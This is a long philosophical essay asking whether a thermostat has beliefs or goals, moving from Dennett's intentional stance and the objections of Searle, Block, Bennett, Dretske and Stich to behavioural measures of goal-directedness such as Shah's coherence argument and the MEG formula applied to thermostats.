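Although Dennett's criterion for being a believer is behavioural, he says it "puts a severe constraint" on the internal structure of systems more versatile than a thermostat. He gives the example of adding an eye to the thermostat. An eye that only detected shivering objects could be fairly simple, but general-purpose vision would need an enormously more complicated internal structure.

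Dennett's reason is what he calls combinatorial explosion. Making a system handle ten per cent more inputs or words tends to make its insides orders of magnitude more complex. Lookup tables show how this could happen. The thermostat's policy fits in a table with six entries, one for each combination of three temperature ranges and two switch positions. A table with a response for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries, and ten more inputs would multiply that by 1,024. Nobody could build such a table and no brain could hold one, so anything that copes with that many situations must use a more compact method.

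Dennett thought the brain must use a system of representation whose principles can be extended indefinitely, and that human language was the only known model of such a system. This is an argument for a "language of thought", in which each belief is a structure in the brain whose parts correspond roughly to the words of a sentence. He expected some version of the idea to prove correct. But he noted that every version so far suffered from combinatorial explosion itself, and he insisted that the success of the intentional strategy did not prove any of them.

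Dennett's criterion is therefore still behavioural. It constrains a believer's internal mechanism only because, as a matter of engineering, few mechanisms could produce such varied and sensible behaviour. The constraint is very weak for a thermostat, since a bimetallic strip can control the temperature just as well as a computer that compares options. Dennett must therefore count both as believers or neither.

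According to Dennett, we first discover that the intentional strategy works on a system, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. Many people would instead look for representations inside the system first, and attribute beliefs if they found them. For Dennett, an internal feature counts as a representation only because it helps to regulate how an intentional system behaves. On this view, the bend of the thermostat's strip represents the temperature because it works the switch. A thermometer glued to the casing would be more accurate, but it would not be one of the thermostat's representations, because it would not affect what the thermostat does.

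### Does the thermostat pass the test?

Premise 1 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. On the second, stricter reading, the intentional stance must also give predictions that the design stance does not give just as easily.

The thermostat counts on the first reading because anyone who assumes that it wants the room at about 20 °C will correctly predict what the heater does nearly all the time.

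The thermostat doesn't clearly qualify on the stricter reading. Suppose the heater is off and the room has cooled to 19.8 °C. A rational agent that wanted 20 °C and knew the temperature would turn the heater on, but the thermostat waits until 19.5 °C. We could say instead that it wants any temperature from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. But then it already has what it wants at 19.8 °C, and we can't predict from that desire whether the heater will be on or off. Someone who knows the design can predict that the heater will stay off.

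Or suppose the boiler breaks down. An agent that wanted a warm room would try something else, but the thermostat does nothing more. We can explain this by saying that it knows of no other way to warm a room, but we know this only because we know how it works. At each step, we use our knowledge of the design to correct the intentional prediction, and we gain nothing from the intentional stance. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, also by Bennett, concludes from this kind of case that the account in terms of beliefs and desires is false, because one rule about switching temperatures covers everything the thermostat does.

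Some thermostats contain a metal strip and others a computer chip, so a rule about the bending of metal misses what they have in common. The intentional stance covers them all with "it wants the room at 20 °C", and the design stance does so with "its designers made it to keep the room at about 20 °C". Dennett's example of the alarm clock shows that the design stance, too, can ignore what a device is made of. This weakens an argument that a defender of the thermostat could borrow from Dennett's example of the stockbroker, whose order for 500 shares has the same effect however the broker places it.

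### What Dennett's text supports

Several passages of *True Believers* fit the reading on which reliable prediction is enough to make something an intentional system. Dennett says that even in the worst cases on his list, which includes lightning, the intentional strategy works "at least a little bit", and that this distinguishes intentional systems from everything else. When he discusses why the strategy works on the thermostat, he calls it an intentional system without qualification. He first defines an intentional system as "reliably and voluminously" predictable, but when he restates the criterion immediately before the thermostat passage, he writes only "reliably predictable".

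That omission may be an accident, but it matters. An observer can make thousands of correct predictions about a thermostat in a winter, all by applying one short rule. The thermostat therefore qualifies if "voluminously" means a large number of predictions, but hardly does if it means predictions about many different kinds of situation. The improved thermostat would qualify in the second sense, because people could predict what it would do if its usual dealer raised prices, a visitor complained or someone left a window open.

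The word "degenerate" also leaves the question open. Mathematicians call a single point a degenerate circle, with a radius of zero, and for many purposes they count it as a circle. Dennett may have meant that the thermostat is a limiting case in this sense. But he also writes that it has "belief-like states" and that these have meaning only "of a sort", and people don't usually describe a true believer that way.

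The best evidence for the stricter reading is that Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional strategy adds no predictive power. His list of things for which it does add predictive power includes people, animals and computers but not thermostats. A few lines later, he grants that engineers can fully understand a simple thermostat without the strategy, which he calls a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people who are less mechanically minded.

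Dennett raises the point about engineers as part of an objection. If a thing had beliefs because someone needed the intentional stance to predict it, a thermostat would have beliefs for a householder but not for an engineer, and Dennett rejected that dependence on the observer. He could instead say that the thermostat qualifies because the stance predicts its behaviour correctly, whoever uses it, but the stance also predicts the lectern's behaviour correctly.

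These passages suggest that Dennett used the easier test to include the thermostat and the harder one to exclude the lectern. The thermostat does have a better claim than the lectern, because it responds to its surroundings and we can get its goal from its purpose instead of inventing one to fit. A rule requiring some variety in behaviour would separate the two, but Dennett doesn't state one, and it would be a different criterion from either reading.

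The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), gave another reason for including the thermostat. He compared calling it intentional to "admitting 1 or 2 to the number system", and warned that a very demanding criterion would be like starting the numbers at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. Nobody needs arithmetic to count one apple, but arithmetic is simpler if 1 is a number. Similarly, a theory of belief may be simpler if it includes cases where talk of belief is hardly worth the trouble. This is a good reason to have a broad technical term, but it doesn't show that the thermostat wants anything in the ordinary sense.

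McCarthy also thought that what people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of beliefs and goals, even though repairers use the design and physical stances. He suggested that the intentional stance might be an example of the design stance, since a system with limited information and computing power has to work in a certain way to achieve its goals. If so, it would be odd to require one stance to outperform the other. Dennett similarly explained that the strategy works on thermostats because their designers made them easy to understand and operate in this way. A householder who wants 20 °C can turn the dial to 20 without thinking about the strip.

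### Dennett's later remarks

Some of Dennett's later statements favour the stricter reading. Bennett quotes him as writing in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that only something with a great deal of complex structure and processing could be an intentional system "of any interest". A thermostat could still be an intentional system on this wording, though not an interesting one. Bennett wanted Dennett to go further and say that only something with that complexity could be "genuinely" intentional.

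A remark Dennett made in 1988, which Bennett also quotes, is harder to reconcile with counting the thermostat. He wrote that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". A bimetallic strip and a switch are a very simple mechanical explanation. The word "fancy" may exempt the thermostat, since half a dozen beliefs with almost no content are not very fancy. But if a simple mechanism can count against an intentional account, then reliable prediction is not enough to justify that account, because learning how the mechanism works does not make the predictions less accurate.

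Bennett thought Dennett often relied on a stricter condition without making it part of his doctrine. On this condition, we may attribute beliefs and desires only when doing so unites behaviours that share no simpler description. He thought adopting it openly would stop Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

In *The Computational Perspective*, a later interview, Dennett described the intentional stance as something to try on "something complex in nature". He said it reveals highly predictive patterns that cannot be reduced "in any meaningful sense" to patterns at the physical level. But the thermostat's behaviour reduces to that level very easily. Dennett also said that all animals are intentional systems, and so are some parts of a person.

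The stricter reading does not require a magic moment. The intentional stance doesn't help us predict the simple thermostat, but it helps a little once the device can respond to complaints as well as temperature, and a great deal once it can shop for fuel. Dennett could therefore have kept his gradual series and started it with a slightly more complex device. He may not have cared where it started. In the same interview, he said that any exact definition of computation or of life would be too rigid, and recommended ignoring the question of how to define either.

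## Philosophers who require more than predictable behaviour

Dennett hedged about whether a thermostat has beliefs, but John McCarthy attributed beliefs to even simple thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). A year later the philosopher John Searle cited this as a sign that the whole approach had gone badly wrong. Other philosophers have since proposed conditions that a system must meet to have beliefs or goals. Some concern behaviour, and the thermostat fails them because it does so little. Others concern what is inside a system or how it came to be that way, and a system could fail these however well it behaved.

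### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy gives his thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Dennett allows his thermostat beliefs about the boiler, but McCarthy gives his no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy's thermostat also doesn't need to understand the idea of "too cold", because those words belong to our language.

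McCarthy decides what a machine believes by pairing its internal states with sentences. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. For the thermostat, this is a list of three pairs. He then judges the whole scheme by several standards. The beliefs should be consistent, include the more obvious consequences of one another, and change sensibly as observations come in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two schemes explain the machine's behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. By that last standard, stones have no beliefs, since a stone does nothing that a belief could help to explain. McCarthy does not include complexity among the standards, and he points out that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to find beliefs or goals in a car.

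McCarthy called this method structural because it assigns beliefs to internal states. He distrusted behavioural definitions of mental qualities, since one mental state can keep another from showing in behaviour. For example, someone may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. His position shows that one can reject behavioural definitions and still attribute beliefs to a thermostat. If someone cut the wires between the thermostat and the boiler, the thermostat would no longer control anything, but McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it.

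McCarthy had used this kind of reasoning at home. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, which prevented the downstairs controller from turning off the hot water. A plumber could have listed the same possible faults without mentioning beliefs: a bad sensor upstairs, a bad sensor in the tank, or a stuck valve. McCarthy claimed only a "modest intellectual benefit" for ascribing beliefs to thermostats.

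### A theory that finds beliefs everywhere

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) attacks "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Searle thought McCarthy's remark that thermostats can have beliefs refuted the theory behind strong AI. He held that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false. He said he was asserting this without argument, but he gave a reason why it matters. A science of the mind ought to tell us how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and it can't do that if thermostats and livers have minds too.

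According to Searle, real beliefs have propositional content, meaning that to believe is to believe that something is the case. They have conditions of satisfaction, which are the ways the world must be for them to be true. They also have a direction of fit, in that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Finally, they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

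The thermostat does better on the first part of this list than Searle allows. The bend of the strip is supposed to match the room's temperature, and the heater changes the temperature to match the dial. The bend can also be wrong. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy imagines telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. He thinks this is a good use of concepts the child already has. Searle would answer that the strip is "supposed" to match the temperature only because people want it to. In his view, we talk this way about tools because they extend our own purposes. The thermostat does worse on the rest of the list, because nothing in a device with three states corresponds to a hesitant or superstitious belief.

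McCarthy also denied that he attributed beliefs to everything. Searle had listed telephones, adding machines and light switches among the things that would have beliefs on McCarthy's view, but McCarthy meant only systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed in terms of beliefs. This answers the light switch example but not Searle's main complaint, which he could make about the thermostat alone.

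Searle argues that even perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching incoming symbols with outgoing ones by shape alone. By following the rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

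Some people replied that Searle is only part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy disagreed, and compared the case to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who share one body. He argued that the process the man carries out may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, provided that the process meets certain other conditions.

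If a robot behaved just like a person, Searle would be unable to resist thinking it had a mind until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He thought intentionality depends on the causal powers of the brain. Whether other materials could have the same powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. But he didn't say what gives the brain these powers, so his account is little help in judging whether an unfamiliar system has intentionality.

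Dennett was dismissive of conditions like this. *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994) describes his work with a team at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot with sensors for touch and something like pain. He thought that if Cog could find a thorn in its finger and pull it out, its builders would not care that it lacked "intrinsic intentionality", unless the lack would cause it to make mistakes. This is a good reply to someone who wants to build or predict a robot, but it doesn't answer Searle's question, which was what we are attributing to a robot when we say it has a mind.

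### Behaviour that one mechanism covers

Jonathan Bennett's objection is friendlier, because he agreed with most of Dennett's approach. He asked why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its beliefs when chemistry goes deeper and is more precise. His answer is that explanations by beliefs and desires show a pattern that a chemical explanation would leave out. It is not enough to say that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we are free to describe things as we like. Because the explanation has to show such a pattern, Bennett wanted Dennett to adopt a stricter "unity condition", which requires talk of beliefs and desires to unite behaviours that have no simpler description in common.

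He contrasts two animals. One lives in water, and whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. A single kind of stimulus always produces a single kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention what the animal wants. The other animal runs, swims, climbs and kills, sometimes in response to a smell and sometimes in response to a sound. The only thing these situations share is that the animal can do something in them to get food, and its movements share only a tendency to get it, so nobody can describe the pattern without mentioning food. Someone who sees the pattern can also make predictions that no list of reflexes would supply, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit by some means or other.

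Real animals make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the rule. The situation only has to seem, to the animal's senses, like one in which it could get food, and the animal only has to move in a way that would probably get food in such a situation. In his example, an animal that catches flies sometimes snaps up a bit of bark that the wind blows past. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may just want something small and dark. To decide, Bennett would look at what else it does. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it was after a fly and made a mistake.

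The thermostat fails the unity condition because its one switching rule makes it like the animal with the tentacles. The candle raises the same difficulty as the bark, since we could say either that the thermostat is wrong about the room or that it is right about the air beside the strip. An animal's other behaviour might settle the question, but the thermostat has none.

Even so, Bennett thought a thermostat has the bare structure of intentionality, because it acts as though it wanted something and believed its action was the way to get it. He denied even this of the drinks machine that Dennett and Haugeland imagined being shipped to Panama. The machine can't have the goal of getting coins, because nothing it does gets coins into it.

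It is hard to say how much variety is enough, and Bennett accepted that the condition is a matter of degree. Suppose a thermostat can light the boiler, close the blinds and shut an air vent, movements that have only their effect on the room in common. Despite this variety, if a reading below 19.5 °C triggers all three, one rule still covers everything. Dennett's improved thermostat meets the condition much better, because very different inputs can each lead it to any of several remedies.

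Bennett later noticed a gap in his own account. A pattern in past behaviour might be a coincidence, so if an animal has run, swum and climbed for food, we still need a reason to expect it to dig when only digging will work. Bennett gives two possible reasons, and thinks either would be enough. The first is that the animal's ancestors passed on a whole set of mechanisms because those mechanisms got them food. The second is that an animal that has food as a goal, and can learn which movements bring it, will probably have learned to dig if it has had the chance.

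### Who did the wiring

Fred Dretske gave learning a much larger role, most fully in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He asked whether the meaning of an internal state ever explains what a system does. A soprano singing a word on a high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Similarly, a brain state about food might cause an animal to dig without the state's meaning making any difference.

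Dretske's answer depends on separating two questions about a thermostat. The first is why the heater came on at six this morning. It came on because the room got cold, which bent the strip and closed the contact. The second is why the bending of the strip turns on a heater, when it could just as well have rung a bell. It turns on a heater because someone wired it that way. They chose the strip because its bend indicates the temperature, meaning that the bend varies reliably with the temperature. So what the strip indicates does help to explain the wiring, but only because an engineer knew about it and wanted warm rooms, which makes the purpose behind the wiring the engineer's.

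Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly, gets sick, and avoids orange butterflies from then on. A state of its brain already indicated that an orange butterfly was in front of it. After the illness, that state makes the bird turn away. The state acquired this effect because of what it indicates, and nobody had to know about butterflies or wire up the bird. Dretske holds that this is how a state's meaning can explain the behaviour of the system it belongs to.

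Bennett reports that Dennett based intentionality on evolution and argued at length against basing it on learning. In Dennett's view, a drinks machine has "beliefs" only relative to what its owners want it for, and an animal has beliefs only relative to the functions for which natural selection favoured its features. If so, it can't matter much that someone else wired the thermostat, since natural selection produced much of our own wiring. Bennett objects that people attributed beliefs and desires to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. He thinks we can tell what an animal wants from how it deals with its surroundings, without knowing how it came to behave that way.

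Dretske's argument excludes the strip but not every thermostat. A manufacturer could fit one with two sensors, one by the window and one near the sofa, and a small program that gives more control of the boiler to whichever sensor was controlling it when people complained less. After a month, the sensor by the sofa runs the boiler, because it indicates the temperature where people sit. An engineer wrote the learning rule but didn't choose which sensor would end up controlling the boiler. This device is at least partly like the bird, and so is an AI system that gets its internal connections from training.

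The argument also has an awkward consequence. If the manufacturer copies the finished settings into a thousand new thermostats and turns off the learning in all of them, including the original, they will all be alike inside and behave alike, but only the original's wiring will have come from its own learning. Knowing that the copies' settings came from the factory doesn't help anyone predict what they will do next.

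### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block aimed at the whole idea that behaviour is enough. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), took as his target the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could devise, one based on Alan Turing's test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. On Block's improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. He then described a machine that has this capacity and, he thought, no intelligence:

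1. A large team lists every exchange of sentences that two parties could type in an hour.
2. The team keeps only the exchanges in which the second party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team might model them on one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The team records all of these exchanges on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
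5. When the judge types again, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types the fourth. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He thinks the example extends beyond typing. Eyes and ears can distinguish only a finite number of inputs in a given time, so in principle a team could write a table for a robot that would act just as a person would in any situation. The intentional stance would predict this robot's behaviour as well as it predicts anyone's, so by the criterion in *True Believers* the robot would have beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

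Block's machine would be too large to build, but his argument only requires that it be conceivable. He takes the definition to be a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible exchanges, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller version, which stores the exchanges as a branching tree with one reply to each remark. Only the judge's fifty sentences can then vary, which reduces the number to about 10⁷⁵⁰, still too many for anyone to build the machine.

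The table's size matters more to Dennett, because his argument from combinatorial explosion relied on it to connect behaviour with internal processing. Block reports that Dennett raised the explosion as an objection at a conference in 1978 and proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids the explosion. Block replies that this concedes the point, because it puts a condition on the internal processing. He also finds the condition unclear. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is enough, some smaller version of the table might qualify too.

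By 1994, Dennett had changed his answer to say that merely conceivable machines don't matter. He compares belief to magnetism. Magnets attract iron and have a certain alignment of atoms inside. Dennett thinks physicists would say that if they ever found something that attracted iron without that alignment, they would have more important things to worry about than what to call it. Similarly, he accepts that a brain full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs. If something with such a brain behaved like a believer, his whole theory of mind would be in ruins, and that would matter far more than whether to call it a believer.

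He also questions whether looking up an answer is a sign of stupidity. Sailors sensibly used to find their position from tables worked out in advance. If we learned that Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to remarks nobody had made yet, we might admire him less, but the jokes would still be his. A table of witty answers would likewise be the product of intelligent work done earlier. Looking inside might leave us unsure whose intelligence produced the answers, but we would still know that intelligence was involved.

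Dennett and Block are closer on this point than they seem, since Block also says that the machine's intelligence is really its programmers'. But then the thing whose behaviour we can predict is not the thing that does the thinking, and nobody can discover this from the conversation alone. *Get Real* doesn't remove that difficulty. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues more directly that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that its internal processes are beside the point. For example, one might ask the machine about this morning's news. Block had anticipated that, and suggested that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for twenty-five years.

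Dennett's amendment doesn't exclude the thermostat, because a six-entry table is far too small for a combinatorial explosion. Block calls his machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and the thermostat's is even more elementary. But Block was writing about thought and reason. Someone could agree that neither device thinks and still hold that a robot that always found its way to the coffee had the goal of getting coffee, whether or not it used a lookup table.

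### Too simple to be irrational

Dennett's method begins by assuming that a system is rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this assumption was wrong about people. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that he later reprinted, Stich (2011) gives the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake in a calculation, or forgotten to allow for a nearby asteroid that he could see through the window. Both are ordinary explanations, but neither makes sense if he believes everything that follows from his other beliefs. Likewise, when a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we suppose that he is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he is a thief or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

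Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" is that talk of beliefs no longer applies once someone is irrational, and Stich thinks the boy is enough to refute it. The "soft line" is to start from ideal rationality and then allow for limited memory and faulty reasoning, choosing whichever flaws best predict the person's behaviour. In *True Believers*, the predictor lowers the estimate of someone's rationality as mistakes come to light, which is something like the soft line. Dennett had earlier been uneasy about this, saying that building a permitted level of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that allowed a certain number of illegal moves.

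Stich doubts that we know what a system ought to believe. When a fly passes, it is unclear whether a frog should believe that there is an insect on its right, that there is food there, or only that a flick of the tongue will bring something tasty. Evolution doesn't settle this, because natural selection favours useful beliefs, and these can be false. An animal that avoids every food similar to one that once made it sick will survive even if most of its beliefs about what is poisonous are wrong.

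Stich doesn't apply any of this to the thermostat, but if an intentional system is an ideally rational one, the thermostat is, oddly, a better example than the astronaut. A thermostat that holds McCarthy's three beliefs one at a time can't contradict itself, and its beliefs have hardly any consequences for it to overlook. A candle can give it a false belief but can't make it reason badly.

The soft line avoids this result, but then the thermostat's perfect record is very little evidence that it has beliefs and desires. If the room is at 17 °C and the heater is still off, we could say that the thermostat failed to notice the cold, stopped wanting a warm room, or failed to see what to do about it. We could test the boy with an easier sum, but no further test separates these explanations of the thermostat's failure, so we just say that the contact has stuck. The assumption of rationality helps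 us predict people because they could have acted less sensibly on the same beliefs and desires, whereas the thermostat does no reasoning that the assumption could describe.

Stich would drop Dennett's ideal of rationality and compare other creatures with ourselves. He holds that when we say someone believes the room is too cold, we mean that they are in a state like the one that would lead us to say sincerely that it is too cold. The state must also combine with other beliefs in a similar way. Our belief that a room is too cold may lead us to fetch a jumper, look for an open window or worry about a guest. The thermostat's state only closes a switch, so it resembles our belief very slightly.

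Stich also pointed to a concession Dennett had made. Dennett had allowed that we might discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled by Martians from a distance, and that this would upset our view of them as believers. But the puppets' behaviour would be exactly as predictable as before. Dennett could answer, as he did about the lookup table, that there is certainly a believer here and we were wrong about where it is. Even so, we could not find that out from the puppets' behaviour alone.

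### Which objections reject the behavioural approach

Suppose again that a small computer replaces the thermostat's strip and switches the heater at exactly the same moments. Bennett's unity condition excludes both devices for the same reason, since one rule covers everything that either does. His condition concerns the variety in a system's behaviour across actual and possible situations, so someone with a behavioural definition of goal-directedness can adopt it, and the dog will still count as goal-directed while the thermostat will not. They can also accommodate Stich's complaint about ideal rationality by attributing to a system whatever mixture of goals and failings best predicts its behaviour.

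The other objections go further, because they allow that two systems could behave alike in every situation even though only one has a mind. For Block, the difference may lie in how a system processes information, and for Dretske, in how it acquired its wiring. For Searle, it lies in the causal powers of the system's material. Stich's own theory also allows for such a difference, since it identifies beliefs with internal states that cause behaviour.

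But rejecting the behavioural approach is not by itself a reason to favour internal search. The computer in the thermostat does run a small search, comparing two predictions and picking the better one. Searle would still deny that it wants anything, because it is only running a program. Dretske would say that an engineer put the program there for the engineer's own reasons. McCarthy, who also looked at internal states, would probably say that both the strip and the computer want the room to be OK.

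## Behavioural measures of goal-directedness applied to a thermostat

Someone who keeps to a behavioural definition despite these objections still has to make it precise. The definition "a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function" rules nothing out, because every possible behaviour maximises one.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding the utility function. Take any policy, let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Then define

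U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Under this function, the policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. For a thermostat, the function gives 1 for having the heater on in a cold room or off in a warm one. For a thermostat with a jammed switch, it gives 1 for having the heater on at any temperature.

Shah was replying to the argument that a very intelligent AI will maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue its goals dangerously. This argument relies on "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes do worse than it could have done. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Shah's answer is that an AI could fit a utility function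 without being goal-directed, since everything fits one.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about records of past behaviour. Any record is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have rated that history above all others. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, still thinks the arguments matter, since pressure towards coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her definition is narrower than Shah's recipe, which rewards actions regardless of their outcomes.

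A behavioural definition can avoid being empty by restricting which goals count, for example to goals about outcomes, or by requiring that explaining a system by its goal work better than explaining it without one. Researchers have tried both, and the thermostat qualifies as goal-directed much more readily under the first approach than under the second.

### How MEG works

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a measure of how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy. MacDermott and colleagues designed it to capture Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They illustrate it with the mouse that finds cheese to its left or right with equal chance. The calculation has four steps:

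1. Choose the decision variables, which describe what the system does, and the target variables, which describe what it might care about. Here the decision is which way the mouse goes, and the target is whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function of the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
3. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
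4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with random guesses.

The third step keeps other assumptions out of the prediction. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.6. It could do this by succeeding 80% of the time on each side, or by always succeeding on the right and succeeding 60% of the time on the left. The utility function doesn't distinguish left from right, so a prediction based on it alone should treat them alike, as the most random policy does. Considering every average utility, not just the highest, also lets a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese count as goal-directed.

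For a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

m(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

where s is the situation, U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d in it, and the sum covers all the options. The number β stands for how reliably the system picks the better option. If β is 0, it chooses at random. As β grows, it picks the better option more and more often, and if β is negative, it tends to pick the worse one. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has a β of ln 2, or about 0.69.

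The score is then

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(D | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where D is the decision the system actually makes, n is the number of options, the sum covers all its decisions, and E means the average over the system's actual behaviour. A prediction that gave probability 1 to what happened has a logarithm of 0, and less confident predictions have negative ones. Predicting the 80% mouse as well as possible gives an average of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing left or right at random gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

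Doubling every utility, or adding five to each, doesn't change the score. Some related methods lack this property. If you fix β at 1, the prediction for a mouse that always gets the cheese averages −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2, even though both utility functions express the same preference.

### The thermostat's score

A thermostat's problem looks much like the mouse's. Suppose the room is equally likely to start cold or warm, and the thermostat sets the heater on or off. Turning the heater on makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room hot. With the heater off, a cold room stays cold and a warm room stays comfortable. The decision is the heater setting, and the target is whether the room ends up cold, comfortable or hot. The scores below follow from the formula, but MacDermott and colleagues did not calculate them.

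"Comfort" in the table means a utility of +1 for comfortable and −1 for anything else. "Hotter is better" means −1 for cold, 0 for comfortable and +1 for hot.

| Device | Comfort | Hotter is better | Best score for any utility function of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Wired backwards | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
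| Switches at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The working thermostat always makes the room comfortable. Anyone who assumes it maximises comfort can predict the heater with certainty, so the thermostat gets ln 2, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A thermostat that is right 80% of the time scores the same as the 80% mouse, because the calculation is identical.

The backwards thermostat heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones cold, yet it also gets the top score for comfort. This is because β can be negative, and a policy that always avoids comfort predicts the device perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note this property. They see the score as a measure of how unlikely it is that a system's results are an accident, and a device that never makes the room comfortable probably does not avoid comfort by accident. For anyone who dislikes this property, they suggest making the score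 negative when a policy does worse than random, which would give the backwards thermostat −0.69 for comfort.

The unit that is stuck on makes the room comfortable only if the room started cold, which is half the time. Tossing a coin would do as well, so assuming that the unit aims for comfort doesn't help us predict its behaviour, and it scores 0 for that goal. If the goal is instead a hotter room, leaving the heater on is the perfect policy, and the same unit scores 0.69.

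The last column is for an observer who doesn't know what goal the device might have. MEG is then the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. If the class contains every function of the result, the working, backwards and stuck thermostats all get the top score. In this small model, every policy fits some utility function, because we can choose separately how strongly the function favours heating in a cold room and in a warm one. The score then measures only how random the device is, so the emptiness problem arises again even though the target leaves out the heater setting.

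We can reduce the stuck unit's score to 0 by using a coarser target that records only whether the room is comfortable. No utility function of that target predicts the stuck unit's behaviour better than chance, and the working thermostat still scores 0.69. But we chose this target because we already thought the purpose of a thermostat was to keep the room comfortable.

Even in this model, restricting goals to outcomes excludes some behaviour if the device responds to something that the target omits. Suppose a thermostat heats cold rooms on odd dates but not on even dates, and never heats warm rooms. No utility function of the room's final condition can explain the difference between the dates, so the device scores at most 0.35. MacDermott and colleagues mention another remedy, penalising complicated utility functions.

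### Harder tasks and costly mistakes

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind blows it an extra square up 30% of the time. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff, and loses 1 anywhere else.

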